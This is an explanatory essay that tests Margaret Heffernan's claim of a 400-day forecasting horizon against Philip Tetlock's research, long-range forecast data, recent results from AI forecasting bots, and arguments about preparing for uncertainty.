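# Margaret Heffernan on superforecasting and how far ahead anyone can forecast

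## What does Heffernan say about forecasting and superforecasters?

Margaret Heffernan is a writer and former BBC producer who ran technology companies in the United States and now teaches at the University of Bath. Mitchinson's profile, *Margaret Heffernan*, credits her with eight books and five posts as chief executive. In *Uncharted* (2020) and related talks and interviews, she argues that even the best forecasters can forecast little more than a year ahead, and that organisations should stop basing their plans on longer-range forecasts.

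Heffernan draws on the research of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock made his name with a study of predictions by academics and pundits that ran from 1984 to 2004. On average they did no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, a comparison Maclean's repeats in *Superforecasting offers a vigorous argument for common sense*. From 2011 to 2015 he and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world events, and the organisers scored them once the outcomes were known. Superforecasters are roughly the top 2% of those volunteers, chosen for their measured accuracy rather than their credentials. The publisher of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* mentions a Brooklyn filmmaker and a retired pipe installer among the participants,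 and says the best of them beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, treats the project as a guide to making accurate predictions. Heffernan cites Tetlock's research for a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast.

### The 400-day figure

That limit is a forecasting horizon, the furthest ahead that forecasts of a given kind are still usefully more accurate than chance or a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. In an August 2021 interview, ExCo Leadership's *Our Mental Models For Trying To Forecast The Future Just Don't Work*, Heffernan said that forecasting with the most rigorous tools "will help you see about 400 days out, at the most", and that a great deal of uncertainty remains even then. For people who work less rigorously, she said, the horizon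 is probably 150 days. She credited this to "early research done by Philip Tetlock".

She gave the same two numbers earlier that year in Aubrey's *How to Thrive in Uncharted Times*, where the 400 days apply to the "super forecaster", someone who reads widely, without ideological bias, and constantly compares forecasts with what happened. Her own article *Prepare for Surprises* (2021) adds that such people attach probabilities to their conclusions and adjust them as new information arrives. This is a fair description of how superforecasters work, but it makes "early research" a puzzling label, since Tetlock identified superforecasters only in the tournament that began in 2011, long after his study of experts.

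Heffernan's claim was milder at first. In her TED talk *The Human Skills We Need in an Unpredictable World* (2019), she said that experts and forecasters "are reluctant to predict anything more than 400 days out". The publisher's description of *Uncharted* also refers to reluctance. By 2021, the claim was that they can't predict that far ahead. Reluctance doesn't necessarily mean inability, because a forecaster might decline a three-year question either because any answer would be a guess or because nobody wants to wait three years to score it.

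Neither number comes with a measure of accuracy or a type of question. How far ahead anyone can forecast varies enormously with the subject. A demographer can say something useful about the population of France in ten years' time, while a currency trader may struggle to predict next week's exchange rates. So 400 days can at most be a typical figure for the sort of political and economic question that Tetlock's volunteers faced, if his data support even that.

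### The three-legged stool

Heffernan is mainly interested in how a short forecasting horizon affects management. She describes the standard method of running a company as a three-legged stool of forecasting, planning and executing. Managers estimate what is coming, commit money and people to a plan that fits the estimate, and then carry it out as cheaply as they can. If the forecast is good for a year and the plan runs for five, most of the plan has no reliable forecast to support it. She repeated the point in 2025 on Murray's podcast *How to Lead and Thrive in an Unpredictable World*, complaining that companies "still imagine that we can plan three, five years ahead".

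Efficiency then makes a wrong forecast more damaging. A manager who trusts the forecast has good reason to cut the spare stock, spare staff and slack in the schedule that would have absorbed a surprise. In the interview with Aubrey, Heffernan gives the example of the coronavirus pandemic, which caught efficiently run health systems without enough equipment, beds, doctors or nurses.

The argument holds even if forecasts have some value, provided that organisations commit themselves further ahead than they can forecast and that mistakes are expensive. Both conditions apply to a hospital or a chip factory, but much less to a firm that updates its forecast every quarter and changes its plan to match, which is close to what superforecasters do with their own probabilities. The stool image hides this difference, because a stool fails all at once when a leg breaks, whereas a plan can be corrected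 along the way.

### Complicated and complex systems

Heffernan explains why the forecasting horizon is so short by distinguishing complicated systems from complex ones. In Morris's interview *Margaret Heffernan on how to navigate the future*, she described this distinction as fundamental to her once she had understood it. A complicated system may have many parts, but cause and effect are visible in it and its patterns repeat predictably. In a complex system, patterns exist but don't repeat on schedule, small changes can have very large effects, and expertise goes out of date quickly. Methods designed for complicated systems work well in those systems but mislead managers when used elsewhere.

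Her clearest example of both, in Anderson's *Margaret Heffernan on acting in times of uncertainty* (2021), is air travel. Check-in, baggage and in-flight meals are complicated. Different companies often provide them, and making each service profitable takes work, but the job is much the same every day, so efficiency is the right aim. The flight itself is complex because a bird strike or freak weather may disrupt it. Designers therefore give a plane more engines and operating systems than it needs, so it can keep flying when one fails. Heffernan calls this robustness and distinguishes it from resilience, the ability to recover after an accident.

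In both the TED talk and *Prepare for Surprises*, Heffernan tells of an American supermarket chain that got the distinction wrong by treating a shop full of people as an assembly line. It removed the supervisors of its meat, vegetable and bakery teams and had software hand out tasks one at a time. The software had no way to detect that a customer had dropped a box of eggs, or that the local high school had told every pupil to bring in a coconut the next day.

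Heffernan believes this kind of mistake has become more common because the world has changed. She said in 2019 that much of it had gone from complicated to complex over the past 20 or 30 years, and *Prepare for Surprises* names globalisation and pervasive communications as the causes. This produces events she calls generally certain but specifically ambiguous. For example, the Bank of England expects another banking crisis but cannot say when or why it will come.

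She calls the condition "ineradicable uncertainty". The usual term is fundamental uncertainty, which more data or better methods cannot turn into reliable probabilities. Her examples do not all fit it. Nobody can say which flight will hit a bird, but engineers know roughly how often it happens, and that rate helps them decide how much protection to build in. Dropped eggs are similar. But the maker of plastic straws, whose staple product became unacceptable almost overnight, had no run of similar cases from which to work out a rate. Much of the dispute between Heffernan and the forecasters depends on how many important questions have enough similar past cases to work out a rate.

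### What she does not claim

Heffernan has said several times that forecasting has its uses, though quotations about 400 days can make her sound as if she wanted it abolished. She told ExCo Leadership that existing models of the future are not useless, but that "we can't depend on them to the degree that we do". She told Aubrey that she had looked at economic and political forecasting, the profiling of terrorist events, the intelligence community's work on wars, and genetics, and that all of these are useful but none gives "rock-solid forecasting about the future".

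That is a very high standard, and superforecasters do not try to meet it. A forecaster who says 70% expects to be wrong three times in ten. Heffernan is therefore partly criticizing executives for treating forecasts as promises, and on this she and Tetlock largely agree. She cites with approval his finding that the more famous forecasters are, the less likely they are to be right.

She also thinks that some kinds of looking ahead work. In the interview with Morris, she accepted short-term prediction, such as predicting her own next three months, and very long-term thinking about principles and values, though not about detail. She rules out detailed plans for the years between. In *Uncharted*, she judges a forecast partly by its effect on readers. One that "stupefies isn't helpful", in a line quoted in a review of the book by the retail association IADS, but one that prompts fresh thinking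 can be. By that test, a forecast that turns out wrong can still have been worth making. She objects to preparing only for the future someone has predicted, and proposes preparing for several.

### Three forecasters and a crash

Heffernan begins her case in *Uncharted* with three Americans who built the economic forecasting business in the early twentieth century. All three had suffered from tuberculosis, and she suggests that living with such an unpredictable disease made them crave certainty. Irving Fisher, an economist at Yale, filled his house with employees who copied prices onto index cards, which he used to build indexes meant to show the state of the whole economy. Roger Babson applied Newton's third law to business, reasoning that every boom would bring an equal and opposite slump, and drew a "normal line" through his charts to show which was due. Warren Persons, a statistician who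 ran the Harvard Economic Service, distrusted theory and searched past data for situations resembling the present one. Heffernan points out that choosing which trends to watch is already a kind of theory.

In early October 1929, Fisher announced that stocks had reached "a permanently high plateau". The market collapsed on 24 October. Fisher spent months insisting that recovery was close, and lost his fortune by holding on to his shares. Persons's service found no precedent for the crash in its records and kept predicting a normal recovery until it closed in 1931.

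Babson's record supports the argument less clearly. BizEd Magazine (2020) says all three failed miserably to predict the Great Depression, and Dialogue Review also reports that they did not see it coming. Heffernan's own chapter is more careful, noting that Babson did forecast a crash and came out of 1929 with his reputation enhanced. But he had issued the same warning in each of the two previous years, always saying a crash would come "sooner or later", and in May 1931 he told investors that the market had hit bottom. The economy took another decade to recover. The Richmond Fed's account of the period credits Babson with an early grasp of the business cycle but calls his methods crude.

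The chapter offers persuasive evidence about confident experts with something to sell, but much less about a 400-day horizon. Fisher's plateau lasted less than a month, well within the 150 days that Heffernan allows ordinary forecasters, so he did not fail because he forecast too far ahead. None of the statements she quotes includes a probability, and "sooner or later" cannot be scored because it has no date. Tetlock designed his tournaments to eliminate these faults. Also, if the world became complex only in the past few decades, that complexity cannot explain what went wrong in 1929.

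Reviewers liked the book, and Heffernan told Morris that it had been nominated for two major business book prizes, though she does not think of it as a business book. McQuilkin and Chakrabarti's *How To Embrace The Uncertainty Of A Pandemic* (2020) gives the headline of the economist and columnist Tim Harford's Financial Times review as "a plea for fresh thinking". The publisher quotes him calling the book "wise and appealingly human", with an ellipsis just before "wise". In the quoted part of the review, Harford also writes that good books of this type offer theory and evidence, but that Heffernan "steps outside the category entirely", asking readers to enter into particular people's problems and draw their own conclusions. That describes the Fisher chapter well, but it also means that readers have to look elsewhere for the source of the 400 days.

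### Embracing Uncertainty and after

In her next book, *Embracing Uncertainty* (2025), Heffernan takes the limits of forecasting as settled and argues that artists are the people who cope well without certainty. She told Murray that in *Uncharted* she had attacked the idea that enough data would make everything predictable. Afterwards, chief executives kept telling her that their well-qualified recruits were good at following instructions but short of ideas. Writers and musicians, whom she knew from her years in broadcasting, start work without being asked and change course before they have to.

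*Margaret Heffernan on embracing uncertainty*, her 2025 essay, repeats the stool and the figures of 400 and 150 days, this time without naming Tetlock. She adds that the window for accurate prediction "has shrunk", but she gives no earlier, longer figure for comparison, and she was already using 400 days in 2019. She also retells Bertrand Russell's story of the chicken that expects breakfast every morning until the farmer wrings its neck. The story is a good warning against assuming that the future will resemble the past, but it doesn't show how far ahead anyone can forecast, because it counts equally against a forecast for tomorrow and one for 2030.

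If anything, she has become more explicit about the place of forecasting in a well-run company. The good innovators she described to Murray still produce a forecast, "with all the caveats required", and then set aside a share of the expected profit, 15% in her example, for new ideas. The forecast therefore determines the budget for coping with what it misses. In December 2025, in Wormgoor's *Don't Wait for All the Data*, she again accepted that efficiency has its place where work is predictable and repetitive, and urged leaders to decide before they have all the information. She gave the example of novelists who begin a thriller with one or two characters and no plot. Her website lists a May 2026 interview titled "The End of Forecast, Plan, Execute!"

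## How far ahead do forecasts stay accurate?

### Scoring a probability

To find a forecasting horizon, researchers first need a way to score probabilities. Tetlock's teams use the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of happening and a 20% chance of not happening. The score is 0.08 (0.2² + 0.2²) if the event happens and 1.28 (0.8² + 0.8²) if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% many times and is right 80% of the time averages 0.32, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The scale runs from 0 to 2, though some researchers count only one of the two squares, which halves every score.

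A Brier score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow would not be impressive. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with each other, or with a simple rule such as "nothing will change". The choice of rule can affect how far ahead forecasts seem accurate. On questions about rare events, a forecaster may beat a coin toss even when predicting decades ahead, yet not beat "nothing will change" over any time range.

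### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock reported his long study of experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). It covered 284 experts and 28,000 predictions, according to a 2016 Wharton Magazine article by Tetlock and Gardner. Most of the questions were about events one, three or five years ahead, and the experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields.

The experts were overconfident. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalled that when they were 85% sure of something, it happened roughly 65% or 70% of the time. Specialists did little better than well-read outsiders, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joked to Tetlock that the average expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the New York Times. Kokotajlo notes that simple statistical rules did better than the experts.

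The best of the experts were eclectic thinkers, whom Tetlock calls foxes. The worst were hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Television producers would rather book a guest who is sure the eurozone will collapse than one who lists reasons it might or might not, so hedgehogs get more airtime. This explains the finding about famous experts that Heffernan often repeats. The finding is a good reason to distrust pundits, but it doesn't show how far ahead the less famous experts could forecast.

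Tetlock wrote in *Superforecasting* that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", in a passage that Kokotajlo quotes. This is the best support for Heffernan in the early research, but five years is more than four times as long as 400 days, and Tetlock had not selected these experts for accuracy.

Tetlock has since objected to harsher readings of the book. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write that the study did not show experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps, despite how reviewers read it. It also did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it had no data bearing directly on that. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use the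 book to justify ignoring expert opinion on Brexit.

### The Good Judgment Project

The intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015 covered shorter periods. Forecasters were given about 500 questions, most of which were resolved more than a month but less than a year later. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers looked for questions on which a reasonable forecaster would give a probability between 10% and 90%.

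In the second year, the most accurate superforecaster, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14, while giving every possible answer equal odds would have scored 0.53. The project's official forecasts, which combined its volunteers' forecasts and gave the best volunteers more weight, beat the organisers' control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Luck can't explain much of this, since about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

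Tetlock also found that, across all four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Skill therefore let people forecast a good deal further ahead on questions of this kind.

The tournament's forecasts were too short to show how far ahead superforecasters stay accurate. Tetlock told EA Global that most ran 12 months or less and the longest ran 18 to 24 months, so the tournament did not test three-year forecasts.

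### Where the 400 days may come from

Tetlock does not appear to have published a limit of 400 or 150 days for anyone. The nearest match is a remark he made at a seminar in August 2015, recorded in *Edge Master Class 2015*, that superforecasters could assign probabilities 400 days ahead about as well as regular people could about 80 days ahead (Tetlock, 2015). He was describing curves, drawn by the researcher Mark Steyvers, that show how many real events forecasters caught for a given number of false alarms. Kokotajlo found the accompanying graph hard to interpret.

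If this is Heffernan's source, her number means something different from Tetlock's. He was comparing two groups, and he did not say that either could no longer forecast. On average, the tournament's volunteers were on the right side of 50% on three-quarters of days, compared with 47% for guessing. If superforecasters looking 400 days ahead were about as accurate as ordinary volunteers looking 80 days ahead, their forecasts were probably still quite useful.

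The 150-day figure is harder to trace. Tetlock gives 80 days for regular forecasters in one comparison and 100 in the other. Both figures describe a level of accuracy, not the point where accuracy disappears. Heffernan may have heard the numbers from Tetlock in person or in a talk.

### Why there is no cut-off

Accuracy declines gradually because each extra month allows more time for unforeseen events. Nothing in Tetlock's data suggests a sudden drop after 400 days. Setting a forecasting horizon therefore requires deciding how small an advantage in accuracy is still worth having.

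Suppose a forecaster scores 0.2 on questions three months ahead, 0.3 at one year and 0.4 at three years, where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.5. An insurer with thousands of policies could make good money from the three-year forecasts. A hospital director who has to decide once whether to build a new wing would benefit much less from them. The two could therefore give very different but honest answers about how far ahead the forecaster can usefully predict.

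How quickly accuracy declines also depends on the question. Kokotajlo's example is that information about the weather goes out of date in days, while information about the climate lasts for decades. Tetlock and Gardner doubt that even superforecasters could say much about Google's share price next week, but they think people can usefully forecast whether a legislature will approve a treaty. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so the error was small for a forecast made 20 years ahead. Many other old forecasts on the list are difficult to score because they are loosely worded or refer to technologies that took another form.

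The writer niplav analyzed data from two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, and found that predictions made long before the answer was known were generally less accurate than later ones. But questions that took longer to resolve did not get worse predictions than questions that resolved quickly. The correlations were close to zero, at -0.01 for Metaculus and -0.05 for PredictionBook. This is probably because people writing ten-year questions tend to choose subjects that change slowly, rather than something like a share price on a particular day.

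### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock himself wrote in *Superforecasting* that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the "excruciatingly obvious". He blamed the "butterfly dynamics of nonlinear systems", which is close to Heffernan's account of complex systems. So the two agreed about the cause and differed mainly over how many years ahead forecasts stay accurate.

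He later qualified this at EA Global. He said that if people can forecast so little, one radical implication is that long-range planning makes no sense, but he added that some long-term predictions are possible where there is a strong science base, as with climate and, to some extent, population.

By 2023 Tetlock had some data of his own. As a sideline to the main study, he had asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and another group of 34 in 1997 for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of the 25-year periods ended in 2022. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power after at least one verifiable test. The 1997 group also judged how likely 40 secessions and border changes were. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly and so give forecasters a fair chance.

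They compared the forecasts with a rule that gave every country the same probability, namely the rate at which such changes really did occur. The rule had an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that rate. These are the average Brier scores, on the halved scale where always saying 50% scores 0.25:

| Subject | Years ahead | Rule using the true rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
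|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' 25-year forecasts had half the error of the rule. The specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear in that time and 9% to the rest. On borders, specialist knowledge didn't help, and by 25 years the forecasters were only slightly more accurate than the rule.

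Accuracy depended more on the subject of a forecast than on how far ahead it was made. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, measures how well forecasters rank the events that happen above those that don't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on which countries would have declared nuclear weapons 25 years later. The forecasters scored only 0.86 on which borders would move in the next five years.

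The evidence is thin, as the researchers admit. The nuclear result rests on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters had about a minute for each country and answered on a scale with no step between 0 and 10%, so 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores and projected it forward. It shows border forecasts becoming no better than always saying 50% just after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists stay well ahead even at 100. But always saying 50% is a very poor way to forecast rare events. Someone who had said in 1997 that no border would ever change would also have beaten that method, with a score of 0.23 at 25 years.

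A good track record can be misleading when the forecasts are about rare disasters, because people who give a disaster low odds score well as long as it doesn't happen, whether or not they understand the risk. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-specialists put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had, they would have scored worse.

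The study is a counterexample to Heffernan's argument if she means 400 days as a general limit on accurate forecasting. Her argument is stronger for fast-moving events, which the researchers deliberately left out. A company's five-year plan usually depends on both slow and fast-moving events.

### AI systems as forecasters

Heffernan said in 2021 that AI "won't help" with complex systems, because it learns from data about the past. This was a common opinion at the time. Tetlock and Gardner had written in 2016 that it was hard to imagine AI systems soon doing what superforecasters do. Tetlock later told EA Global that algorithms were not very helpful with questions such as whether the United States would be at war with Iran the following week.

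AI systems have since caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about events a few months ahead. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026; Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). They had improved quickly, since a bot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup and one running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026 (*AI forecasting in 2026*).

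Someone can win a single contest with many entrants by luck, so comparisons between teams are better evidence. Metaculus runs such comparisons in a series called FutureEval, whose main tournament repeats every four months. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that it was 20 points.

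A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president. Its index gives 100 to a forecaster who is always certain and always right, and 50 to one who always says 50%. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. He warns that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Institute states its own conclusion in the title of *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

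Some ForecastBench questions come with a current market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. A bot can therefore get a respectable score on those questions by copying the market. This weakens ForecastBench as evidence of foresight in both humans and machines.

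Together, these results show that Heffernan was wrong about questions a few months ahead. Her reason was weak because superforecasters also learn from the past. In the Good Judgment Project, the technique associated with the most accurate forecasts was looking up how often similar things had happened before. If learning from past data made forecasting in complex systems hopeless, Tetlock's volunteers would have failed too. The questions also went beyond simple, repetitive systems. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 round of FutureEval included questions about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

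But both of those questions had answers within months, like the rest of that round. A tie with professional forecasters on such questions shows that AI can forecast as far ahead as people can, but not whether it can forecast further. Nobody will be able to score a five-year forecast by a 2026 model until 2031. Before then, a firm that could never afford a team of superforecasters may be able to pay for a bot that revises its forecasts every morning.

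Harford worries that managers who simply ask a model for a number miss out on the thinking, just as a student does who has a model write an essay. He argues that a forecast is often valuable because of the work of making it, and cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. His argument fits Heffernan's view that a forecast can be worth making even if it turns out wrong, and it is a better objection to AI forecasting than the one she made in 2021.

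## Can people prepare for the future without forecasting it?

Heffernan also argues that part of the future is uncertain in principle, not just hard to predict. Accuracy scores alone can't settle whether she is right. If she is, organisations should prepare for several futures and stop trying to find out which one is coming.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight proposed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) to use "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. An insurer can cover house fires because it knows roughly how many houses burn down each year. Someone launching a new kind of product has no such rate and must rely on judgment, and Knight thought profit was the reward for judging well.

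John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, call the second kind radical uncertainty. In Prospect's *The radical uncertainties of coronavirus* (2020), they describe it as knowing something, but not enough to act with confidence. They accept probabilities for processes whose causes change little over time, such as road accidents. Politics and business are different because people change their behaviour, partly in response to what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, but astronomers' beliefs about Venus don't affect its orbit. Kay and King add that nobody could have given odds on the invention of the wheel, because anyone able to describe a wheel had already invented it.

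Heffernan puts more weight on the weakness of models. In *Age of uncertainty*, an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, she quotes the economist Paul Krugman admitting that what he left out of his models may matter more than what he put in. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that his own model was an ideology and that faith in unregulated markets was a flaw in it. A child protection agency in Pennsylvania used AI to rate children's risk from its own records, which left out families it had never dealt with. According to Heffernan, a baby left in the snow would have seemed less at risk than a teenager out at night.

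These examples show that people trust models too much, but not that anything is uncertain in principle. Better data would have helped the agency, and Greenspan could have dropped his assumption.

Heffernan's claims about complex systems support her argument better. Small changes can have large effects, which limits exact prediction, but forecasters can still give probabilities, as weather forecasters do every day. Forecasters have more trouble with patterns that don't repeat regularly, because they have no base rate to start from.

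Even so, many questions fall between Knight's two categories. Tetlock's volunteers had no table of past cases for a clash in the South China Sea, yet their probabilities were informative. In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), Tetlock estimated that forecasters can distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty on questions of this type. That is far coarser than an insurer's tables but much better than having no estimate.

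Kay and King reply that superforecasters are good at puzzles, which have a definite answer, while the questions people care about are mysteries, which may not have a clear answer even afterwards. In a 2016 review of *Superforecasting*, Kay gave the example of how many Syrian refugees would reach Europe that year. People really wanted to know how Europe would respond to the crisis, and the number was at best a proxy for that. The criticism is fair but limited, because a forecast of a proxy can still be useful. "How serious will the outbreak be?" is a mystery by their definition, but a hospital director would still value a good forecast of how many beds the hospital will need next month.

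### The epidemic example

Heffernan's main example of uncertainty in principle is the epidemic. In *Expert View*, an article from the first weeks of Covid-19, she wrote that the one certainty about epidemics is that they will break out. Nobody knows which disease will break out, where or when. She acknowledged that AI can spot an outbreak early and forecast its spread, as the Canadian firm BlueDot had just done, but only once the pathogen has appeared. "So we can't plan. But we can prepare," Heffernan had said in her TED talk the year before.

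Heffernan admires the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that develops vaccines before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Its chief executive, Richard Hatchett, features in an extract from *Uncharted*, *Epidemics Move Fast Everything Depends on Speed* (2020). CEPI works on several diseases at once and wants three to six candidate vaccines for each, because some will fail. It also gets to know doctors, scientists and officials in advance. During the 2015 Ebola outbreak, researchers took five months to set up clinical trials, and they spent much of that time building relationships they could have built earlier. Efficiency becomes a priority again once a vaccine works and factories have to mass-produce it.

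All this is sensible, but it depends on several forecasts. The number of candidates needed depends on how often candidates fail. To take invented numbers, if each had a one-in-three chance of working, independently of the rest, three candidates would give a 70% chance of at least one vaccine and six would give 91%. CEPI also builds relationships in countries where, in Heffernan's words, outbreaks are "most likely", which is a rough probability.

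CEPI also had to choose which diseases to prepare for. Heffernan notes that it was already working on vaccines for beta coronaviruses, the group that includes the Covid-19 virus, so researchers did not have to start from scratch. This was more than luck. Tetlock said on Conversations with Tyler that epidemiologists had regarded such an outbreak as a serious danger for about 20 years, and he cited a 2007 warning about SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats. The experts could not predict the year, but they had considerably narrowed down which disease it might be.

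Kay and King think there is no sensible answer to how likely a coronavirus outbreak was in Wuhan in December 2019. They may be right, but CEPI needed to know which groups of viruses were most worth spending its money on, not the probability of that particular outbreak.

### Spare capacity, experiments and scenarios

CEPI's unused vaccines are a form of spare capacity, which Heffernan recommends wherever a failure would be disastrous. Her other examples in the TED talk are banks that hold more capital than they need in a normal year and small countries that negotiate trade deals with many partners. Kay and King describe how Northern Rock, a British bank, did the opposite and announced plans to return "surplus" capital to its shareholders shortly before its funding dried up.

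When nobody knows what will work, Heffernan recommends experiments. Dutch home-care nurses used to follow schedules that set their visits to the minute, until a nurse called Jos de Blok proposed letting them decide what each patient needed. According to Heffernan, patients recovered in half the time and costs fell by 30%. De Blok tried something similar with the fire service, but it failed because the service was too centralised. A trial like this can replace a forecast if it costs little and produces results quickly, but a bank can't use one to find out how much capital it needs to survive a crash.

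For larger questions she recommends scenario planning, in which managers describe several possible futures and ask what they would wish they had done beforehand in each. Her example is the oil company Shell, which used this method in the early 1970s to prepare for a rise in oil prices, and prices rose steeply in 1973. She mistakenly told Anderson that Shell had imagined a fall in prices and was ready when they fell that year, but this doesn't affect her main point that Shell took seriously something most people in the industry had dismissed.

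In the same interview, though, she said that some of the resulting options "will be too risky for an unlikely outcome". To rule those out, managers have to judge how unlikely the outcome is, so her method includes a forecast.

### What is worth preparing for?

Tetlock has made this objection in print, replying not to Heffernan but to Nassim Taleb, the writer and former options trader, who had attacked superforecasting as useless for rare disasters. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) agreed with Taleb that society should do much more contingency planning. But they argued that serious preparation "becomes very expensive very fast", so governments have to set priorities, which means making probability judgments whether they admit it or not.

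Suppose, for example, a disaster would cost a company 1,000, and preparing for it costs 5 a year and would halve the loss. Preparation then saves 500 if the disaster comes. On average, it pays only if the yearly chance of disaster is above 1%, because 1% of 500 is 5.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Average saving per year | Cost per year | Chance of at least one disaster in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
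| 0.5% | 2.5 | 5 | 12% |
| 1% | 5 | 5 | 22% |
| 2% | 10 | 5 | 40% |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 93% |

At 2% a year, the company has about a 40% chance of a disaster within 25 years and no idea which year it would happen. This is the situation Heffernan describes. Preparing is worthwhile, but only because the yearly chance is 2% and not 0.5%. The company therefore needs to know the probability to decide whether to prepare, even though it doesn't need to know the date.

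A company that the disaster would bankrupt might reasonably pay more than the average saving. If it treats the loss of 1,000 as though it were 2,000, the threshold falls to 0.5% but doesn't disappear.

Better forecasts can also make preparation cheaper by reducing false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with rough curves for questions like those in the intelligence tournament. To catch 84% of the events that happen, a superforecaster would raise a false alarm for 50% of those that don't, compared with 67% for a regular forecaster. They also give an invented example in which intelligence briefings in late 2019 raise the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, which would justify a prudent president spending ten times as much on preparation.

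Heffernan's best reply is that some measures help in so many different futures that a very coarse estimate is enough. Suppose the same 5 a year goes on cash reserves, which would halve the loss from any of four unrelated disasters, each costing 1,000 and having a yearly chance of 0.5%. No single disaster would justify the expense, but across all four the reserves save an average of 10 a year, twice their cost. The company doesn't need to know which disaster is most likely, or even to have listed them all, so long as it is confident that the total chance is above 1%. Cash, cross-trained staff and good supplier relationships all work this way, as does much of what she recommends.

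People can't prepare without forecasting when the preparation has to be specific. Cash can pay for extra nurses in an emergency, but not for a vaccine whose development had to start five years earlier. CEPI can't develop vaccines against everything, and money it spends on one virus can't go to another. Even with general reserves, managers have to decide whether to hold three months' cash or three years', which depends on how often they expect trouble and how bad they expect it to be.

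None of this guarantees that anyone can supply the probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefits of superforecasting methods probably shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows at what point the methods stop being worth the effort. In *How to Upgrade Your Company's Judgment* (2016), Tetlock and the management scholar Paul Schoemaker put the timing of the next game-changing technology among problems that are "just too hard to crack". Taleb, Richman and colleagues continued the dispute over rare disasters in *The Probability Conflation* (2023). The estimates are therefore often worst where a mistake would do the most harm. That is a good reason to allow a wide margin for error, but a government that can afford to prepare for only three of ten possible catastrophes still has to choose among them.

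Pessimistic guesses don't solve the problem either. Tetlock said on Conversations with Tyler that epidemiologists could have got more attention by exaggerating. But if they had announced a 30% to 50% chance of a new virus jumping to humans every year and it kept not happening, people would have stopped listening.

### Combining scenarios with short-range forecasts

Tetlock and Heffernan do not appear to have debated each other or replied to each other in print. The list of videos on Heffernan's website, which runs to May 2026, includes no event with him. But Tetlock has written about scenario planning and wants to combine it with forecasting.

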